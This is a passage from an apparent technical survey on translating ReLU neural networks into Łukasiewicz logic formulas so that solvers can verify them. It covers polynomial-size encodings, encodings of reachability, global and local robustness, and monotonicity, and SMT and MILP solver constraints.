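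If the formulas give a wrong value in even a small part of the input space, a proof about them is no longer a proof about the network. These failures are rare in practice. In the 2025 experiments, 1 of 1,100 random networks lacked the lattice property. It had five hidden layers of five neurons and 91 regions, and 36 ordered pairs of regions violated the condition. In the November 2026 experiments, Preto and Finger found 3 cases among 700 networks. All three were among the 100 widest networks, which had seven neurons in each layer, so the rate in that group was 3%. It is unclear whether the rate keeps rising with width, since the 2025 experiments included 25 networks with ten neurons per layer and none of them failed.

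Testing for the property requires solving up to 2m³ linear programs for m regions. One of the three faulty networks had 638 regions, so testing it could require more than 500 million. Building the minima takes another m² linear programs.

### Neuron by neuron

Zhang and Bölcskei's method gives each neuron a formula and connects the formulas as the network connects the neurons, so it avoids regions. In E, however, the hidden neurons exceed 1, with h1 reaching 4/3 and h2 reaching 3/2.

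Zhang and Bölcskei replace each such neuron by several neurons with the truncated identity, each of which contributes at most 1. If the ReLU neuron computes ReLU(f) and its maximum is M, then

ReLU(f) = TId(f) + TId(f − 1) + … + TId(f − ⌊M⌋),

where ⌊M⌋ is M rounded down. If f is 2.3, for example, the terms are 1, 1 and 0.3. The number of new neurons is ⌊M⌋ + 1. In E, each hidden neuron becomes two:

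- TId(4/3·x1 − x2) and TId(4/3·x1 − x2 − 1)
- TId(x1 − x2 + 1/2) and TId(x1 − x2 − 1/2)

The output neuron now adds four inputs and the bias 1/2. At (1/8, 1/2) the four values are 0, 0, 1/8 and 0, and the output is again 5/8.

Zhang and Bölcskei then write a formula for each neuron and replace every variable that stands for another neuron's output with that neuron's whole formula. This gives a single formula for the network, but it can become very long because a neuron's formula is copied everywhere its variable occurs. For example, the hat function, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second, has the formula (X ⊕ X) ⊙ ¬(X ⊙ X), with four occurrences of X. Applying the function repeatedly gives a zigzag with more and more teeth, and each application multiplies the number of occurrences by four. After s applications, the formula contains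 4ˢ occurrences of X, which is more than a million at s = 10.

The length of the formula depends on the network as well as on the function it computes. When Zhang and Bölcskei started from a network with a single hidden layer that computes the same zigzag, the length grew like 2^(2^(s+1)). For s = 3, that is on the order of 65,536 occurrences instead of 64.

Preto and Finger adapt the method to avoid copying text. They name each neuron's output and use that name in later formulas, just as doubling does for large multiples. This removes the growth caused by substitution but not the growth caused by splitting.

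A neuron that computes ReLU(1000x) has a maximum of 1,000 and becomes 1,001 neurons, although its weight takes only ten binary digits to write. Each further digit doubles the number of neurons, so the size of the result is exponential in the length of the weights, even though it grows only moderately with their numerical value.

Small weights can cause the same problem in a deep network, because splitting neurons in one layer gives the next layer more inputs. Suppose every layer has one neuron with weight 2 and no bias. In the first layer, the neuron's maximum M is 2, so it becomes 3 truncated neurons. The next neuron then receives three inputs, each with weight 2, so its maximum is 6 and it becomes 7 neurons. The following layers have 15 and 31, and the tenth has 2,047. In their 2026 version of the method, Zhang and Bölcskei round M up instead of rounding it down and adding 1. When M is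 a whole number, this avoids a neuron that always outputs 0. The number of neurons still doubles from layer to layer, reaching 1,024 in the tenth.

### Dividing by the maximum

The construction that Preto and Finger published in November 2026 keeps the number of neurons fixed. They divide the weights and the bias of a hidden neuron by its maximum M, so that its output stays within [0,1], and they multiply the weights that the next layer applies to this output by M. The two changes cancel each other out:

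M · TId(f/M) = ReLU(f).

If f is negative, both sides are 0. If f is positive, f/M lies between 0 and 1, so the truncated identity leaves it unchanged, and multiplying by M gives f again. A neuron whose maximum is at most 1 can stay as it is.

A neuron's weighted sum is largest when the inputs with positive weights are 1 and the others are 0, so M is the bias plus the sum of the positive weights, or 0 if this is negative. In deeper layers, a neuron's inputs all depend on the same network inputs and may never take these values together, so M can be an overestimate. The equation still holds, because it only requires M to be at least as large as the true maximum. Finding the true maximum would itself be a verification problem.

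For E, the maxima are 4/3 and 3/2, and the normalised network is:

- t1 = TId(x1 − 3/4·x2)
- t2 = TId(2/3·x1 − 2/3·x2 + 1/3)
- output = TId(4/3·t1 + 3/2·t2 + 1/2)

The input (1/8, 1/2) passes through the two networks as follows:

| Step | Original network | Normalised network |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron | ReLU(−1/3) = 0 | TId(−1/4) = 0 |
| Second hidden neuron | ReLU(1/8) = 1/8 | TId(1/12) = 1/12 |
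| Sum in the output neuron | 0 + 1/8 + 1/2 | 4/3·0 + 3/2·1/12 + 1/2 |
| Output | 5/8 | 5/8 |

Every neuron of the normalised network computes a truncated linear function, so each has an encoding of its own, a formula with side conditions. Let φ1, φ2 and φ3 be the formulas for the two hidden neurons and the output neuron. What remains is to connect them, and Preto and Finger do this with linking formulas, which are bi-implications that make two values equal. Each layer gets its own input variables, here A1 and A2 for the hidden layer and B1 and B2 for the output neuron. Each neuron also gets a variable for its result, here H1, H2 and Y. The links are:

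- X1 ↔ A1 and X2 ↔ A2, which pass the network's inputs to the hidden layer
- φ1 ↔ H1, φ2 ↔ H2 and φ3 ↔ Y, which name the results
- H1 ↔ B1 and H2 ↔ B2, which pass the hidden results to the output neuron

The variable Y represents the network, and the side conditions are these seven links and the side conditions of the three neurons. The formula φ1, for example, is A1 ⊖ 3Z, where Z stands for a quarter of A2. At (1/8, 1/2), φ1 has the value max(0, 1/8 − 3/8) = 0 and φ2 has the value 1/12. The links copy these values to B1 and B2, and φ3 then gives Y the value 5/8.

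The encoding must also have a satisfying valuation for every input, and Preto and Finger show that it does. The encodings of different neurons share only the variables for the layer inputs. One can therefore compute every neuron's output from the input, assign these outputs to the linked variables, and complete the valuation for each neuron separately.

### Why the encoding stays small

Preto and Finger measure the size of a network by the number of binary digits in its weights and biases, plus the description of its connections. They prove that the encoding's length and the time to build it are bounded by a polynomial in this size. The normalised network has as many neurons as the original, each neuron's encoding is polynomial in the length of its coefficients, and the links add only a few short formulas per neuron. The variables are numbered in binary, so the length of their names grows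 only logarithmically with the number of variables.

The length of the coefficients also stays under control, even though normalisation multiplies and divides them in every layer. Multiplying a common denominator for all the maxima in one layer by a common denominator for the next layer's weights and biases gives a common denominator for the next layer's maxima. A product has roughly as many digits as its factors combined, so each layer adds at most the length of its weights and biases to the length of the denominators. The same holds for the numerators, apart from a small addition for the number of terms in each sum.

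In the chain of neurons with weight 2, for instance, the maxima after normalisation are 2, 4, 8 and so on. The tenth is 1,024, which has eleven binary digits. The values still double with every layer, as they did with splitting, but the tenth layer has one neuron with a longer weight instead of a thousand or more neurons.

### How fast the translation runs

Preto and Finger implemented all three methods in C++ and ran them on randomly generated networks with one output neuron. Each weight and bias was the sum of a random whole number, usually −1, 0 or 1, and a random fraction between 0 and 1. They recorded the processor time and the length of the resulting formulas for each network, counting 1 for each variable or negation and 2 for each connective that joins two formulas.

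The first comparison used 100 networks of each width from one to seven neurons, each with five hidden layers as wide as the input layer. The neuron-by-neuron method was much faster than the regional one but produced longer formulas. Most of the regional method's running time goes to the linear programs that compare pieces, but its lists of regions tended to be considerably smaller than the networks produced by splitting. The polynomial-size construction was faster than the neuron-by-neuron method and produced shorter formulas. When Preto and Finger extended the comparison of these two methods to 20 neurons per layer, the gap widened, and the number of neurons after splitting grew sharply.

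They then tested the new construction alone on networks with ten hidden layers of up to 50 neurons each. Translating one of the largest networks, which had 500 hidden neurons, took less than 5 seconds on average. Changing the range of the whole-number part of the weights affected neither the translation time nor the formula length.

These times cover only writing the formulas. Proving properties of the network, which requires a solver, is by far the harder task. A short encoding helps the solver, but satisfiability in Łukasiewicz logic is NP-complete, so even short formulas can take exponentially long to decide. The networks were also random rather than trained, so they are weak evidence of how hard a trained network would be to verify.

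A more practical limitation is rounding. The theorem is about exact fractions, but the program computes the normalised weights in floating-point arithmetic and then rounds them to fractions whose numerators and denominators stay below a fixed limit. The formulas may therefore describe a slightly different network, and the difference could become large in wide and deep networks. With 50 neurons per layer and random weights of this kind, the maxima grow by a factor of roughly 33 per layer, so after ten layers they are on the order of 10¹⁵. The output neuron's weights are multiplied by these maxima, and a fraction with a bounded numerator may be far from the right value. Exact arithmetic would avoid the problem, but the formulas would be longer and the computation slower. A proof about the deployed network would need either exact arithmetic or a bound on the error.

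### Training networks that are already formulas

Another approach is to restrict the network during training so that no translation of fractional weights is necessary. In a Łukasiewicz neural network, all neurons use the truncated identity, all weights are −1, 0 or 1, and the biases are whole numbers that match particular connectives. If a neuron has p weights equal to 1 and n weights equal to −1, its bias determines what it computes:

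- With bias 1 − p, it is the strong conjunction of its inputs, with ¬ in front of those that have weight −1.
- With bias n, it is the strong disjunction of the same terms.

For example, TId(x1 + x2 − 1) translates to X1 ⊙ X2, and TId(−x1 + x2 + 1) translates to ¬X1 ⊕ X2, which is the implication X1 → X2. The classifier |x1 − x2| from the running example also fits this pattern if its hidden neurons use the truncated identity, because X1 ⊖ X2 abbreviates X1 ⊙ ¬X2.

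Training normally adjusts weights in small steps, so it doesn't end at whole numbers by itself. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, compares three ways to get there:

- The Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, a method that uses curvature as well as slope, trains the network while a smooth function pulls the weights towards whole numbers. Success depends on the starting point.
- Straight-through estimation runs the network with rounded weights but applies the updates to unrounded copies of them.
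- Proximal regularisation adds a penalty for weights that are not −1, 0 or 1, and another that pushes weights towards 0.

With the first method, Leandro also uses residual blocks, in which a shortcut adds a layer's input to its output. The neuron that joins the two paths has two inputs with weight 1, so it computes ⊙ if its bias is −1 and ⊕ if its bias is 0. Any other whole-number bias makes its output constant. These joining neurons are therefore readable whatever the rest of the block computes, but the layers inside the block are not guaranteed to be.

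Results on six small datasets, with ten training runs per method on each, show how much the restriction to whole-number weights hurts training. The Levenberg–Marquardt method reached whole-number weights in all ten runs on the artificial MONK-3 classification task, in nine runs on heart disease data and in none on breast cancer data. The other two methods always reached them by construction, but on five of the six datasets the proximal method produced a classifier that gives the same answer for every input. Mean accuracy with straight-through estimation ranged from 57.2% to 70.4%.

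Only one experiment, a run on MONK-3, produced a formula in which every neuron matched a connective exactly. The formula, ¬(body_shape ⊕ jacket_colour), had an accuracy of 97.2%, but the same method averaged 71.4% over ten runs on this dataset, so this was a lucky run. Leandro also presents a heart disease formula, found with the proximal method, that uses 5 of 22 features and classifies 85.0% of the test patients correctly. The same paper lists an accuracy of 60.0% for this method in every run on this dataset, so the 85.0% figure needs confirmation.

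The strict rule for biases is needed only for readability. A neuron such as TId(x1 + x2 + x3 − 1) is neither a conjunction nor a disjunction of its inputs, and Leandro replaces such neurons with the closest small formula, which may be an approximation. But because the neuron has whole-number weights, McNaughton's theorem guarantees that an exact formula exists, and Zhang and Bölcskei's rule for lowering coefficients produces one. Someone who needs to verify a network but not read it could therefore allow any whole-number weights and biases, which would leave training more freedom. Whether this would recover enough accuracy for practical use is an open question.

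### Different networks, one function

The original version of E, the version with split neurons and the version with normalised neurons all compute the same function, but their formulas look nothing alike. Zhang and Bölcskei's result, mentioned earlier, shows how such formulas are related. If two non-degenerate networks with whole-number weights and outputs in [0,1] compute the same function, the axioms of the logic are always enough to turn one network's formula into the other's.

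A network is non-degenerate if it contains no obviously redundant parts. Every hidden neuron must be on for some input and off for another, no two neurons in a layer may compute the same function of their inputs, and every hidden neuron must have at least one nonzero outgoing weight. If a network violates one of these conditions, one can make it smaller without changing its output.

The proof relies on Chen Chung Chang's theorem that finitely many applications of the axioms can turn any formula into any other with the same truth function. The axioms are simple equations, such as φ ⊕ ψ = ψ ⊕ φ and (φ ⊙ ¬ψ) ⊕ ψ = (ψ ⊙ ¬φ) ⊕ φ. Both sides of the second equation are the maximum of φ and ψ. For networks with fractional weights, such as E, the result needs additional axioms for division, and for real weights it needs axioms for multiplication by real numbers.

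In one of Zhang and Bölcskei's examples, two networks have different numbers of neurons and different weights:

- ReLU(ReLU(4x − 3) + ReLU(2x − 1) − 1)
- ReLU(3·ReLU(2x − 1) − 2)

On [0,1] both compute max(0, 6x − 5). Both formulas join six copies of X with ⊙ and differ only in their parentheses, so the associativity axiom alone converts one into the other. The axioms can also simplify a network. For example, a branch with the formula (¬X1 ⊙ X2) ⊙ (X1 ⊙ ¬X2) is positive only if each input is larger than the other, which is impossible. The axioms reduce this formula to 0, so one can delete the branch from the network.

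One can therefore simplify an encoding with the axioms before giving it to a solver, without changing the answer. A proof about one network also holds for any other network that computes the same function, because reachability and robustness depend only on inputs and outputs. This would cover a network pruned exactly, as in the example, but not one compressed by rounding its weights, since rounding usually changes the function.

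The theorem establishes that a derivation exists, but not how long it is or how to find it. Some derivations pass through formulas that match no network of the same layered form, so small changes to one network can't always turn it into the other. Deciding whether two formulas have the same truth function is coNP-complete, as is deciding whether a single formula is valid.

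## Stating reachability and robustness as formulas

Each of the three translations produces a formula φ whose value equals the network's output when the side conditions Φ hold. Preto and Finger use φ and Φ to turn questions about the network into questions about satisfiability and entailment. *Proving properties of binary classification neural networks via Łukasiewicz logic* (2023) gives their encodings of reachability and robustness, and Preto's thesis contains proofs of both. The encodings apply to a binary classifier with a single output f(x1, …, xn), here called the score. A score of at least 1/2 means Yes.

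### Reachability

A network reaches the fraction a/b if some input has exactly this score. This is the case if and only if the following formula is satisfiable:

⋀Φ ∧ (Z_{1/b} ↔ ¬(b−1)Z_{1/b}) ∧ (aZ_{1/b} ↔ φ).

⋀Φ stands for all the side conditions joined by ∧. Because ∧ is the minimum, a valuation satisfies the whole formula only if it satisfies every part. The middle part fixes Z_{1/b} at 1/b, and the last part makes the score equal to a/b. To ask whether some input scores at least a/b, one replaces the last part by an implication:

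⋀Φ ∧ (Z_{1/b} ↔ ¬(b−1)Z_{1/b}) ∧ (aZ_{1/b} → φ).

The parentheses around the implication are essential. If the arrow connected everything before it to φ, any valuation that gives φ the value 1 would satisfy the formula, even if it violated the side conditions.

The formula for "exactly a/b" is satisfiable if and only if some input has the score a/b. Suppose a valuation v satisfies the formula. Then v satisfies Φ, so the value of φ is f(v(X1), …, v(Xn)). It also gives both aZ_{1/b} and φ the value a/b, so the input (v(X1), …, v(Xn)) has the score a/b. Conversely, suppose some input x has this score. By the definition of a representation, some valuation satisfies Φ and gives X1, …, Xn the values x1, …, xn. We can also give Z_{1/b} the value 1/b, since Φ either leaves this variable free or already fixes it at 1/b. Then aZ_{1/b} and φ both have the value a/b, so the valuation satisfies the formula.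 For "at least a/b", the same argument works with ≤ in place of the equation.

A satisfying valuation therefore contains a concrete input. Running the original network on this input is a useful check if the translation involved rounding.

The example network E from the previous section reaches 5/8, for instance at (1/8, 1/2). E's output neuron adds two non-negative hidden values to a bias of 1/2, so every score is at least 1/2. The formula for 1/4 is therefore unsatisfiable, and E answers Yes to every input.

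### Finding the highest score

A solver only determines whether a formula is satisfiable, but repeated calls can narrow down the highest score a network reaches. Preto does this by binary search, which works because a score of at least 3/4 is also at least any smaller value. The search first checks whether the network reaches 1. If it doesn't, the search starts from 0 and tries adding 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, keeping each addition for which the formula is satisfiable. After k steps, the true maximum is at least the number found and exceeds it by less than 2⁻ᵏ.

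This takes at most k + 1 solver calls, so a precision of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, takes at most 11. The last call may involve the constant 1/1024, but doubling keeps its definition short.

Running the same search on ¬φ, whose value is 1 − f(x), finds the lowest score. The network can reach every score between the lowest and the highest, and no others, because f is continuous on [0,1]ⁿ.

### Global robustness as an entailment

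Robustness compares two inputs, so its encoding needs two copies of the network. Preto and Finger fix a score threshold a/b of at least 1/2 and a perturbation bound c/d. The network is robust if, whenever an input x scores at least a/b, every input x′ in [0,1]ⁿ that differs from x by at most c/d in each coordinate scores at least 1/2. The corresponding entailment has these premises:

- Φ and Φ′, the side conditions of the network and of its copy
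- Z_{1/b} ↔ ¬(b−1)Z_{1/b}, and the same for 1/d and 1/2, which define the constants
- Pi → cZ_{1/d} for each input i, which limits the perturbation Pi to c/d
- (X′i ↔ Xi ⊕ Pi) ∨ (X′i ↔ Xi ⊖ Pi) for each input i, which adds the perturbation to the original input or subtracts it
- aZ_{1/b} → φ, which requires the original input to score at least a/b

The conclusion is Z_{1/2} → φ′, which means that the perturbed input scores at least 1/2.

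The copy ⟨φ′, Φ′⟩ must use new names for all the network's variables, including the auxiliary ones, and can safely share only the constants with the original. If both used the same variable for the output of a hidden neuron, the premises would force that neuron to give the same output for both inputs. The entailment would then not cover any perturbation that changes the neuron's output, and a solver could certify a fragile network as robust.

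Truth values are never negative, so Pi gives only the size of a perturbation, and the disjunction gives its direction. Since ∨ takes the maximum of its two sides, a valuation satisfies the disjunction exactly when it satisfies at least one of them.

Truncation keeps the perturbed input between 0 and 1. If xi = 0.95 and Pi = 0.1, then Xi ⊕ Pi has the value 1 rather than 1.05, so the input changes by only 0.05, which is still within the bound. Similarly, ⊖ stops at 0. Because truncation can shorten a perturbation but never lengthen it, every valuation that satisfies the premises describes a permitted pair of inputs. Conversely, we can obtain any permitted pair without truncation by setting Pi to the distance between xi and x′i and choosing the right direction. The entailment is therefore valid exactly when the network is robust.

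Methods without truncation have to treat the edges of the input range separately. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) discusses an encoding that creates a second input by adding a perturbation of up to 0.1 to an input from [0,1]. The second input then ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, so the verifier may report a counterexample at an impossible input such as −0.1. Restricting the original input to [0.1, 0.9] would remove these false alarms but would also exclude valid inputs. The paper's own encoding avoids both errors by splitting the perturbation between the two inputs.

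Preto also shows that, for functions in regional format, reachability is in NP and robustness is in coNP. The polynomial-size translation of November 2026 extends these bounds to the network itself.

### The running classifier by hand

For the classifier f(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2|, the formula φ is (X1 ⊖ X2) ⊕ (X2 ⊖ X1), and it has no side conditions. With the threshold 3/4 and the perturbation bound 1/8, the premises are:

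- Z_{1/8} ↔ ¬7Z_{1/8}, Z_{1/4} ↔ ¬3Z_{1/4} and Z_{1/2} ↔ ¬Z_{1/2}
- P1 → Z_{1/8} and P2 → Z_{1/8}
- (X′1 ↔ X1 ⊕ P1) ∨ (X′1 ↔ X1 ⊖ P1), and the same for the second input
- 3Z_{1/4} → (X1 ⊖ X2) ⊕ (X2 ⊖ X1)

The conclusion is Z_{1/2} → (X′1 ⊖ X′2) ⊕ (X′2 ⊖ X′1).

This entailment is valid. If two inputs each move by at most ε, the distance between them shrinks by at most 2ε. Inputs at least 3/4 apart therefore stay at least 3/4 − 2ε apart, which is at least 1/2 as long as ε ≤ 1/8.

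The property fails when ε is just above 1/8. For example, when ε = 0.13, the input (0.1, 0.85) has a score of 0.75. Moving each number 0.13 towards the other gives (0.23, 0.72), which has a score of 0.49, so the answer changes from Yes to No. Under this valuation, the conclusion has the value 1 − (0.5 − 0.49) = 0.99, but entailment requires the value 1.

Binary search also works for perturbations, since a network that is robust up to some bound is robust up to every smaller one. For this classifier, a search with precision 2⁻¹⁰ proceeds as follows:

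- The entailments for 1, 1/2 and 1/4 fail.
- The entailment for 1/8 holds.
- The entailments for 3/16, 5/32, 9/64, 17/128, 33/256, 65/512 and 129/1024 fail.

After 11 calls, the search returns 1/8. This result alone shows only that the limit is at least 1/8 and below 129/1024, but the hand calculation gives exactly 1/8. A trained network for the same "exclusive or" task can behave differently. In *Logical Approximation and Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Lobo, Finger and Preto tested a piecewise linear approximation of such a network. With the threshold at 3/4, the approximation was robust at 0.25 but not at 0.3.

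### Thresholds that are too low or too high

Global robustness at the threshold 1/2 is impossible for any classifier that gives both answers. The score changes continuously along a straight line from an input with the answer Yes to one with the answer No, so it equals 1/2 at the point after which it first drops below 1/2. This point meets the threshold, but inputs arbitrarily close to it get the answer No. In the running classifier, (0.2, 0.7) has the score 0.5, and lowering the second number by any amount changes the answer to No.

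This argument applies to every classifier except those that always give the same answer. E is one of these exceptions because it never answers No, so it is robust at the threshold 1/2 for every perturbation. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about classifiers with any number of classes and therefore exempts inputs that the network classifies with low confidence. It also uses binary search to find the lowest confidence threshold at which a network is robust. For the running classifier and perturbations of 1/8, this search would find 3/4.

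Any threshold above 1/2 allows some positive perturbation, because a function with finitely many linear pieces has a limited slope, but that perturbation may be too small for the search to detect. The output of the spike network introduced earlier rises from 0 to 1 between 0.504 and 0.505, so its score falls from 3/4 to 1/2 over a distance of 0.00025. A search with precision 2⁻¹⁰ would return 0. With two more calls, it would find the positive bound 2⁻¹².

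A threshold that the network never reaches causes the opposite problem. The function |x1 − x2|/2 has a maximum of 1/2, so no valuation satisfies the premises for the threshold 3/4. The entailment is therefore vacuously valid for every perturbation bound, even 1, which lets any input turn into any other. This mistake is easy to make with real networks. For example, the scores of the rain-forecast network in Preto's thesis stay below 0.54. Before testing robustness, one should check with a single call that the network reaches the threshold.

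### Strict inequalities and the answer No

The encoding covers only the answer Yes. It doesn't carry over directly to No because a score of exactly 1/2 means Yes, so Yes corresponds to f(x) ≥ 1/2 and No to the strict inequality f(x) < 1/2. Formulas have continuous truth functions, so the set of inputs where a formula has the value 1 is closed, meaning it contains its boundary. If the classifier gives both answers, the set where f(x) < 1/2 doesn't contain its boundary, so no formula has the value 1 on exactly that set. Side conditions don't help, because the inputs that allow a satisfying valuation also form a closed set.

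To prove that inputs scoring at most 1/4 keep the answer No, we need a margin in an entailment of the same form. For example, the conclusion φ′ → 49Z_{1/100} requires the perturbed score to be at most 0.49. In the running classifier, a perturbation of ε can raise the score from 1/4 to 1/4 + 2ε, so the answer No is safe for every ε below 0.125, but the entailment with this margin holds only up to ε = 0.12. If a network is robust, some margin always works, because the perturbed scores have a maximum and this maximum is below 1/2. But we don't know in advance how small the margin has to be.

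Searching for a counterexample avoids the margin because neither condition on a counterexample is strict. It consists of an input that scores at most 1/4 and a nearby one that scores at least 1/2. To search for one, one can drop the threshold premise and the conclusion, add φ → Z_{1/4} and Z_{1/2} → φ′ to the remaining premises, and test whether the resulting formulas are satisfiable together. The answer No is robust exactly when they are not. For the running classifier with ε = 1/8, they are satisfiable. The input (0.4, 0.65) scores 0.25, and lowering the first number and raising the second by 1/8 gives (0.275, 0.775), which scores 0.5. So although the answer Yes is robust at this bound for scores of at least 3/4, the answer No is not robust for scores of at most 1/4.

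Claims about a single input involve the same choice between the two kinds of question. In the table, s is any fraction between 0 and 1.

| Claim | What the solver tests | Result if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Some input scores at least s | satisfiability of Φ with "score ≥ s" | satisfiable |
| Every input scores below s | satisfiability of Φ with "score ≥ s" | unsatisfiable |
| Every input scores at least s | entailment of "score ≥ s" from Φ | valid |
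| Some input scores below s | entailment of "score ≥ s" from Φ | not valid |

The 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues proposes a weaker property that forbids only changes from one confident answer to a different confident answer. In their example, altering a few pixels changes the classifier's answer from dog with 95% confidence to cat with 60%. This change is harmless if the user rejects every answer below 80% confidence.

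For a binary classifier, a counterexample to the weaker property is a pair of nearby inputs where one scores at least 3/4 and the other at most 1/4. In the running example, the distance would have to change by 1/2, so such a pair exists only if ε is at least 1/4. The weaker property therefore holds for perturbations up to almost twice as large. It suits systems in which a person reviews uncertain cases, but it doesn't protect systems that act on every answer.

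### Robustness around one input

Most verification tools test local robustness, meaning robustness near one chosen input. To express it in the logic, one replaces the threshold premise with formulas that fix X1, …, Xn at the chosen values. The first copy of the network is then unnecessary, because running the network once gives the original answer. For example, the example classifier's score at (0.1, 0.9) is 0.8, and the answer Yes is safe for perturbations up to 0.15. At (0, 1), it is safe up to 0.25. The global bound of 1/8 for the threshold 3/4 is the minimum of these local bounds over all inputs that score at least 3/4.

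Local proofs have the same weakness as tests, because each covers only a small region. The spike network answers No at all 101 test points, and each answer is robust to perturbations of 0.004, because the spike lies outside every neighbourhood. A global test of the answer No with the same perturbation bound would find the spike, because moving from 0.504 to 0.505 raises the score from 0 to 1.

Global proofs require more computation because both inputs vary. According to Athavale and colleagues, local tools can handle thousands of neurons, whereas earlier global verifiers could handle at most tens. Their new tool, TwoSafe, verifies networks with up to 500 ReLU neurons by computing with approximate bounds instead of exact values. Their 2024 method uses two copies of the network, as Preto and Finger do, but it also has to approximate softmax, the exponential function that commonly turns outputs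 into confidence values. A ReLU–TId classifier doesn't need this approximation because its output is already the score.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use a definition of global robustness that involves neither classes nor thresholds. It requires the outputs for any two inputs within ε of each other to differ by at most δ. This suits controllers, such as adaptive cruise control, whose output is a quantity rather than a class. In Łukasiewicz logic, one drops the threshold premise and, for δ = r/s, uses the conclusion

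(φ ⊖ φ′) ⊕ (φ′ ⊖ φ) → rZ_{1/s},

together with the definition of Z_{1/s}. The left-hand side is the distance formula of the running classifier, applied to the two scores. For the running classifier itself, the property holds if δ is at least 2ε.

### Monotonicity in one input

Two copies of a network can also express properties that have nothing to do with small perturbations. For a rain forecast, one might require that higher humidity never lowers the score if all other inputs stay the same. Monotonicity follows from the same parts as robustness. The entailment below is a derivation from Preto and Finger's method, not a published result. A network is non-decreasing in its first input exactly when

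Φ, Φ′, X1 → X′1, X2 ↔ X′2, …, Xn ↔ X′n

together entail φ → φ′. The implication X1 → X′1 makes the first input of the copy at least as large as the original one, and the bi-implications keep the other inputs equal. The conclusion says that the score doesn't fall. If the entailment is valid, this holds for every pair of such inputs, since each pair has a valuation that satisfies the premises. If it is not valid, a valuation that violates the conclusion provides two inputs for which the score falls. The encoding needs no threshold and no constants beyond those in the network's own side conditions.

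For E, the entailment is valid because x1 enters both hidden neurons with positive weights, and the output neuron adds their results. For the running classifier, the entailment fails because raising x1 from 0 to 0.5 while x2 stays at 0.5 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0. Adding the premise X2 → X1 makes the entailment valid by restricting it to inputs with x1 ≥ x2, where the score is x1 − x2.

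## Deciding the formulas with solvers

A solver checks reachability and robustness by translating each connective into linear constraints on real numbers. Tools that verify networks without encoding them in logic also produce linear constraints. The two approaches differ mainly in how many cases they have to search and how many they can rule out early.

### How hard the questions are

Daniele Mundici proved in 1987 that satisfiability in Łukasiewicz logic is NP-complete. The problem is in NP even though a variable can take infinitely many values, because one can guess whether each ⊕ reaches its cap of 1 instead of guessing the values themselves. Once this is fixed for every ⊕ in a formula, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and linear programming can quickly find a solution or show that none exists. The difficulty is the number of cases, since a formula with 50 occurrences of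 ⊕ has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations.

*New complexity results for Łukasiewicz logic* (Bofill, Manyà and colleagues, 2018) shows that the problem is as hard as classical satisfiability by adding the formula ¬(X ⊕ X) ⊕ X for every variable. This formula has the value 1 only if min(1, 2x) ≤ x, so x must be 0 or 1. Without such formulas, a list of clauses that join variables and negated variables by ⊕ is easy to decide. If every clause has at least two members, giving all variables the value 1/2 satisfies them all. The problem becomes hard again when clauses may contain negated sums such as ¬(¬X1 ⊕ X2), which is X1 ⊖ X2, the first hidden neuron of the running classifier.

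Bofill, Manyà and colleagues point out in *The Complexity of 3-Valued Łukasiewicz Rules* that in two other fuzzy logics, Gödel logic and product logic, a formula is satisfiable exactly when it is satisfiable in classical logic. An ordinary SAT solver, which decides classical satisfiability, is therefore enough for these two logics. It would give the wrong answer for the Łukasiewicz formula Z ↔ ¬Z, which is satisfiable only because Z can be 1/2.

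Validity in Łukasiewicz logic is coNP-complete, and entailment from finitely many premises is also in coNP. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard even without translating them into logic, so the translation doesn't move the problem into a harder complexity class, but it can make individual problems much slower to solve.

### Why entailment needs a separate search

In classical logic, φ entails ψ exactly when the implication φ → ψ is valid, so a program that tests validity can also test entailment. In Łukasiewicz logic, φ can entail ψ even when φ → ψ isn't valid. For example, X entails X ⊙ X, because whenever X has the value 1, so does X ⊙ X. But when X has the value 0.9, X ⊙ X has the value 0.8 and X → (X ⊙ X) has the value 0.9, so the implication isn't valid.

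Łukasiewicz logic has only a local form of the deduction theorem. A formula φ entails ψ exactly when, for some whole number n, the implication from n copies of φ joined by ⊙ to ψ is valid. In this example, n = 2 works. The number depends on the formulas and can be large. If the premise is X and the conclusion is a thousand copies of X joined by ⊙, n must be at least 1,000. Turning an entailment into a single implication would therefore require finding n first.

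Looking for a counterexample directly avoids this problem, but the classical method of adding the negated conclusion to the premises also fails. The formula ¬ψ has the value 1 only if ψ has the value 0, whereas a counterexample to an entailment only needs ψ to be below 1. For robustness, the conclusion Z_{1/2} → φ′ has the value min(1, 1/2 + v(φ′)), which is never below 1/2. Its negation therefore can't be satisfied, and the solver would certify every network as robust.

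The correct search is for a valuation that gives every premise the value 1 and the conclusion a value strictly below 1. For robustness, this means looking for a perturbed input that scores below 1/2. SMT solvers accept strict inequalities. MILP solvers, which optimise under linear constraints with some whole-number variables, generally don't, but they can minimise the conclusion's value while keeping every premise at 1. The entailment is valid exactly when the minimum is 1 or no valuation satisfies the premises.

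### Connectives as linear constraints

For an SMT solver, the connective z = x ⊕ y becomes a choice between two cases:

- x + y ≤ 1 and z = x + y
- x + y ≥ 1 and z = 1

Negation is the equation z = 1 − x. In 2012, Carlos Ansótegui and colleagues used SMT solvers in this way to build theorem provers for infinitely-valued logics. Vidal, Bou and Godo extended their approach to a wide family of fuzzy logics in *An SMT-based solver for continuous t-norm based logics (extended version)*.

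An SMT solver has two parts. One chooses a case for each connective, and the other checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a common solution. If they don't, the solver finds a small set of conflicting choices and avoids that combination from then on.

The formula for whether the running classifier reaches 3/4 has three connectives, X1 ⊖ X2, X2 ⊖ X1 and the ⊕ between them, so there are eight combinations of cases. If the solver first tries the value 0 for both differences, the score is 0, which contradicts the requirement. The solver records that the differences can't both be 0, which rules out two combinations. If it next chooses x1 − x2 for the first difference and 0 for the second, the remaining constraint is x1 − x2 ≥ 3/4. The search ends because the input (3/4, 0) satisfies this constraint.

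A MILP encoding replaces the choice with a variable k that must be 0 or 1. Four inequalities then express z = x ⊕ y:

- z ≤ x + y
- z ≤ 1
- z ≥ x + y − k
- z ≥ k

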